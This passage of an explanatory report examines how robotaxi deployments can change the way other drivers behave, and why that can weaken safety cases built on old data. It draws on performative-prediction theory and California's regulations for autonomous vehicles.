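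Learned models of drivers are more flexible. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses one to predict how a scene would unfold if a particular vehicle behaved differently. In one demonstration, a vehicle advances farther than in the original prediction, which lets another vehicle start driving earlier. Such a model can represent reactions within a scene, but its simulated drivers have the habits of the people in its training data. If it learned from recordings made before robotaxis were common, it would show how those people might respond to a cautious car, but not how they would respond after meeting hundreds of them.

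A company could use performative prediction to update these habits. If a comparison of cities showed that the average gap shrinks by half a meter for every meter the predicted gap shrinks, the company could make its simulated drivers respond the same way. It could then test the next version among simulated drivers who had already adapted to it, before releasing it on real roads.

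## Can a safety guarantee hold when the environment reacts?

Before each release, a robotaxi company has to argue that its cars will be safe on real roads under stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations define the ODD as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate". The conditions they list are area, road type, speed range, weather, time of day and "other domain constraints".

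Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, sets out the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025:

| Condition | What the ODD includes |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, from freeways to parking lots |
| Speed limits | All |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
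| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

None of these conditions concerns the behavior of other road users. The ODD statement mentions traffic only in passing, for example to explain that the cars slow down in fog, as other traffic usually does. The phrase "other domain constraints" could include a condition on traffic, but such a condition would differ from one on the weather because the robotaxis themselves may change how people drive.

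### How a release can undo its own safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company argues that its cars are safe as long as drivers who cut in leave an average gap of at least 8 meters, and cites its latest recordings as evidence that they do. In the hypothetical cut-in loop, the average gap is 9.6 meters before launch, and the first three versions of the software reduce it to 8.6, 8.1 and 7.85 meters. The company can make this argument before each release, because the latest recordings show an average gap above 8 meters. But after the third release the gap falls below 8 meters, so the condition in the safety case no longer holds.

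The argument fails because the evidence comes from traffic around the old version, φ, and the conclusion is about the new version, θ. If α is the highest acceptable risk, the company has shown that DPR(φ, θ) ≤ α. What it needs is

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) ≤ α

The guarantee must hold on D(θ) for the model the company deploys. D(θ) also depends on the size of the fleet, since people may react differently to a thousand cars than to ten. If people adapt slowly, the risk must stay below α both while they adapt and afterward.

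The most direct evidence would be recordings of traffic around the new version after people have had time to adapt, but the company can collect these only by releasing it. Before the release, it needs data from the old version and a limit on how much the traffic could change. The limit would be unnecessary only if the car were safe however other people behaved, which is impossible because no car can avoid every collision when somebody pulls in a meter ahead and brakes.

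### How much risk can the reaction add?

The bound that Jagadeesan and colleagues used to rule out poor models without trying them can also certify a good one. If the new model differs from the old one by d, then

PR(θ) ≤ DPR(φ, θ) + Lεd

where L again limits how fast the loss can change with the data. Suppose the loss is the chance that a cut-in forces the robotaxi to brake hard, and that this chance rises by at most five percentage points for each meter the gap shrinks. If ε is 0.5, a new version whose predicted gap differs by one meter can add at most 2.5 points. If the company estimates from old recordings that the new version would brake hard in 2% of cut-ins, the rate after drivers react will be at most 4.5%. With an ε of 1.2, the limit would be 8%. No robotaxi company can do this calculation with real numbers yet, because ε is still unknown.

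Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, turn the same idea into a release procedure. The developer starts with a decision threshold so strict that the loss is zero, then loosens it in steps. Before each step, the developer adds up three numbers:

- the new threshold's average loss on the latest data
- a margin for sampling error
- a "performativity guard", which is the size of the step times a constant at least as large as Lε

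The developer takes the largest step that keeps the total at or below α, collects new data and repeats. In the braking example, with an α of 5% and a sampling margin of half a percentage point, the one-meter change would be just small enough. The developer would then use new recordings to measure how much risk the reaction had actually added, and there might be room for another step.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer chooses, every threshold deployed along the way keeps the risk at or below α. In tests on real credit records with simulated reactions, the method controlled the risk when the guard was large enough. They acknowledge that the sensitivity is usually unknown, so the developer has to use knowledge of the problem to choose the guard.

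This procedure suits a lender better than a robotaxi company. A lender can start by sending every application to a human reviewer, but the equivalent for a robotaxi company would be to keep its cars parked. The proof also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss in any individual case, whereas a car that brakes more readily may get hit from behind more often.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy can depart from a known safe policy, and uses the safe policy's data to set the limit. The method assumes that the data shift only because the system's own actions change. If the situations the system faces also change, for example because drivers learn over several months to cut in closer, the limit may need recalibration.

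### What can old data guarantee?

A developer who knows how people will react can learn a good model without deploying anything. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, prove this for yes-or-no predictions. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that with enough data, a method will very likely find a model close to the best in its family. In their main case, the reaction changes the probability of an outcome in a straight line:

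new probability = a × old probability + b

The constants a and b can differ between the two predictions. Suppose a road has a 50% chance of being busy. If a navigation app predicts "busy", drivers avoid the road and the chance falls to 0.6 × 50% = 30%. If the app predicts "clear", the chance rises to 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%. On the old data, the two predictions are equally good. After the reaction, "busy" is wrong 70% of the time and "clear" 60% of the time, so the app should predict "clear". The company can score any model this way using only old records.

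With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest in its family by at most

(a term for the flexibility of the model family) + (a constant) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

where n is the number of past cases. Both terms shrink as n grows, as they do in ordinary learning.

However, more data cannot make up for uncertainty about the reaction. If the developer knows the four constants only to within ranges whose widths add up to w, then for every method there is some problem where the excess risk is w/4 or more at least half the time. If the company knew only that b for a "clear" prediction was between 10% and 30%, it could not rule out an avoidable error of five percentage points.

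Kirev and colleagues extend the result to changes in features, provided the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case will become and no kind becomes more than M times as common. The bound is proportional to M. If a rare maneuver could become 100 times as common, the same precision would require about 10,000 times as much data. No finite M exists for a maneuver that never happened before.

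Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, do without knowledge of the reaction's form. They assume a smooth, strongly convex loss and a limit on the sensitivity, and allow the data to depend on the previous round. For a model retrained T times on a sample of n people, their bound has the form

excess risk ≤ (sampling error) + (flexibility of the model family) + K × (m/n)^(1/p)

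Here m is the largest number of people in the sample who change in any one round, and p, which is at least 1, depends on the distance measure. K depends on T. It stays bounded if the reaction is weak but grows exponentially with more rounds if the reaction is strong. A larger sample reduces the first two terms, but it reduces the third only if a smaller share of people react.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate it with German labor records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 of whom changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Under their bound, the model's loss on the wider population can exceed its training loss by about 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed. This guarantee is weak, because forecasting 50% for everybody gives a loss of 0.69. The records also don't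 show which changes a prediction caused.

A looser bound doesn't prove that learning has become harder. For instance, a bank so harsh that all its customers default changes its data completely, but can then predict defaults perfectly. The trade-off applies to what a developer can guarantee without knowing how people will react. In the worst case for these bounds, people in the sample confirm the model's predictions and the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in a test city might make room for a firmer robotaxi, while drivers elsewhere refuse to let it in.

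For the tightest guarantee, the paper recommends deploying the initial model and using later samples only to estimate how strongly people react. Routine retraining would instead replace the initial model.

### Preparing for a range of reactions

Developers who have only a rough idea of the reaction can prepare for the worst one they consider plausible. This approach is called distributionally robust optimization. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start with a best guess at the distribution map and draw a boundary around it. The boundary includes every map whose data stay within a chosen distance ρ of the guess for every model. They then look for the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

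robust risk of θ = the highest average loss of θ under any map inside the boundary

If the true map is inside the boundary, the robust risk is an upper limit on the true performative risk. A company could then satisfy the repaired safety condition by keeping the robust risk below α. But it would first need to show that the true map is inside the boundary, which again requires knowing something about how the environment reacts.

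The distance here is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more or less likely each case has become. With ρ = 0.01, an event with a 50% chance can become at most about 57% likely, but a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 1 in 640. A boundary that allows only small changes in everyday traffic may therefore allow a 1,600-fold increase in crashes, which no company could accept. The boundary also excludes any kind of case that is impossible under the best guess.

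Robust training can also protect small groups. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared it with ordinary retraining on artificial data in which 80% of cases came from one group and 20% from another. When the data reacted weakly to the model, ordinary retraining gave correct predictions for 89% of the majority and 54% of the minority. Robust retraining gave correct predictions for 69% and 67%, so its accuracy was more equal between the groups but lower overall.

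Robust retraining provably converges if ωεβ/γ is below 1, where ω limits how much faster the worst-case data move than the actual data. This adds another unknown to the original condition. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) criticizes the smoothness and sensitivity assumptions behind the result as unrealistic.

### Why an average says little about rare crashes

Suppose one driver in a thousand starts to cut in at 2 meters instead of 8.6. The average gap shrinks by less than a centimeter. But if only one cut-in in 10,000 was that close before, such cut-ins are now 11 times as common. A company that monitored only the average gap would miss the change.

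A bound on the average number of crashes has to be extremely tight to be useful. If a reaction could add 0.001 to the chance of a crash per mile, the guarantee would allow an extra crash every thousand miles. Li and colleagues adapt their method to the average loss in the worst cases, but the guard must then be 10 times as large for the worst 10% of cases and a million times as large for the worst millionth, so the permitted steps become tiny.

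To show directly, with 95% confidence, that serious crashes happen less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without one. At three million miles a week, that takes ten weeks. If the company updates the software or drivers change their behavior during that time, the early miles no longer measure the current risk.

### Staged expansion

Regulators and companies already expand robotaxi service in stages. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended ODD, under a permit for testing with a driver, before they apply to deploy. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), light vehicles need at least 100,000 test miles in total, including driverless testing, before driverless commercial service. At the rate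 Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, we would expect about 0.03 rear-end crashes by other vehicles over that distance. The tests can reveal obvious faults, but they can't measure crash risk, and a small test fleet gives other drivers little chance to learn how the cars behave.

Waymo describes its process as "technology validation and incremental expansion". It validates its technology before starting driverless service in a new area, then continuously monitors performance. In this description, Waymo does not mention measuring whether other road users have changed their behavior.

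### Comparing traffic before and after a release

A company could measure such changes by comparing gaps ahead of its own cars with gaps ahead of human-driven cars nearby. Suppose that after a release, the average gap ahead of robotaxis falls from 8.6 meters to 8.1, while the gap ahead of other cars falls from 9.6 to 9.4. If both gaps would otherwise have changed equally, the release accounts for 0.3 meters of the 0.5-meter drop. But if drivers who get used to cutting in front of robotaxis start doing it to everybody, the comparison underestimates the effect. The company would also have to repeat the comparison several months later, after more drivers had adapted.

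The same measurements could test simulated road users. Rahmani and colleagues list realistic reactions when the car does something new ("counterfactual validity under intervention") among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address. A company could fit its simulated drivers to traffic around two versions of its software, then check whether the simulation correctly predicts the gaps around a third. Waymo uses a learned model of road users in its simulator, but no company appears to have published such a test or a before-and-after comparison of gaps.

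### When should a company reopen its safety case?

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the life of the system. Manufacturers submit a description of how their evidence supports the safety case. The DMV also reviews operating data monthly or quarterly and can request information about incidents. Covington reports that seven specified changes, such as a new level of automation or new days of operation, require a permit modification, with further mileage and safety-case requirements. All seven are changes the manufacturer makes, so a change in how other people drive would not require a modification.

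Companies' reports might not reveal such a change either. California used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The new rules require a report only when a test driver takes over because of a system failure. A car that brakes correctly whenever somebody exploits its caution has not failed, so the company would not have to file a report.

A better trigger would be a limit on the traffic conditions that the safety case assumes. For example, a company could promise to reopen its case if the share of cut-ins with gaps under five meters rose from 9% to 11%. About 1,700 cut-ins would give it an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level, if the cut-ins were independent. This would be much faster than waiting for crashes, but the company would still have to show that short gaps reliably indicate danger.

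Regulators can also limit the conditions in which the cars operate. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026 to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV was responding to the cars' own behavior, and no regulator appears to have restricted a fleet because of how other drivers had learned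 to treat it.
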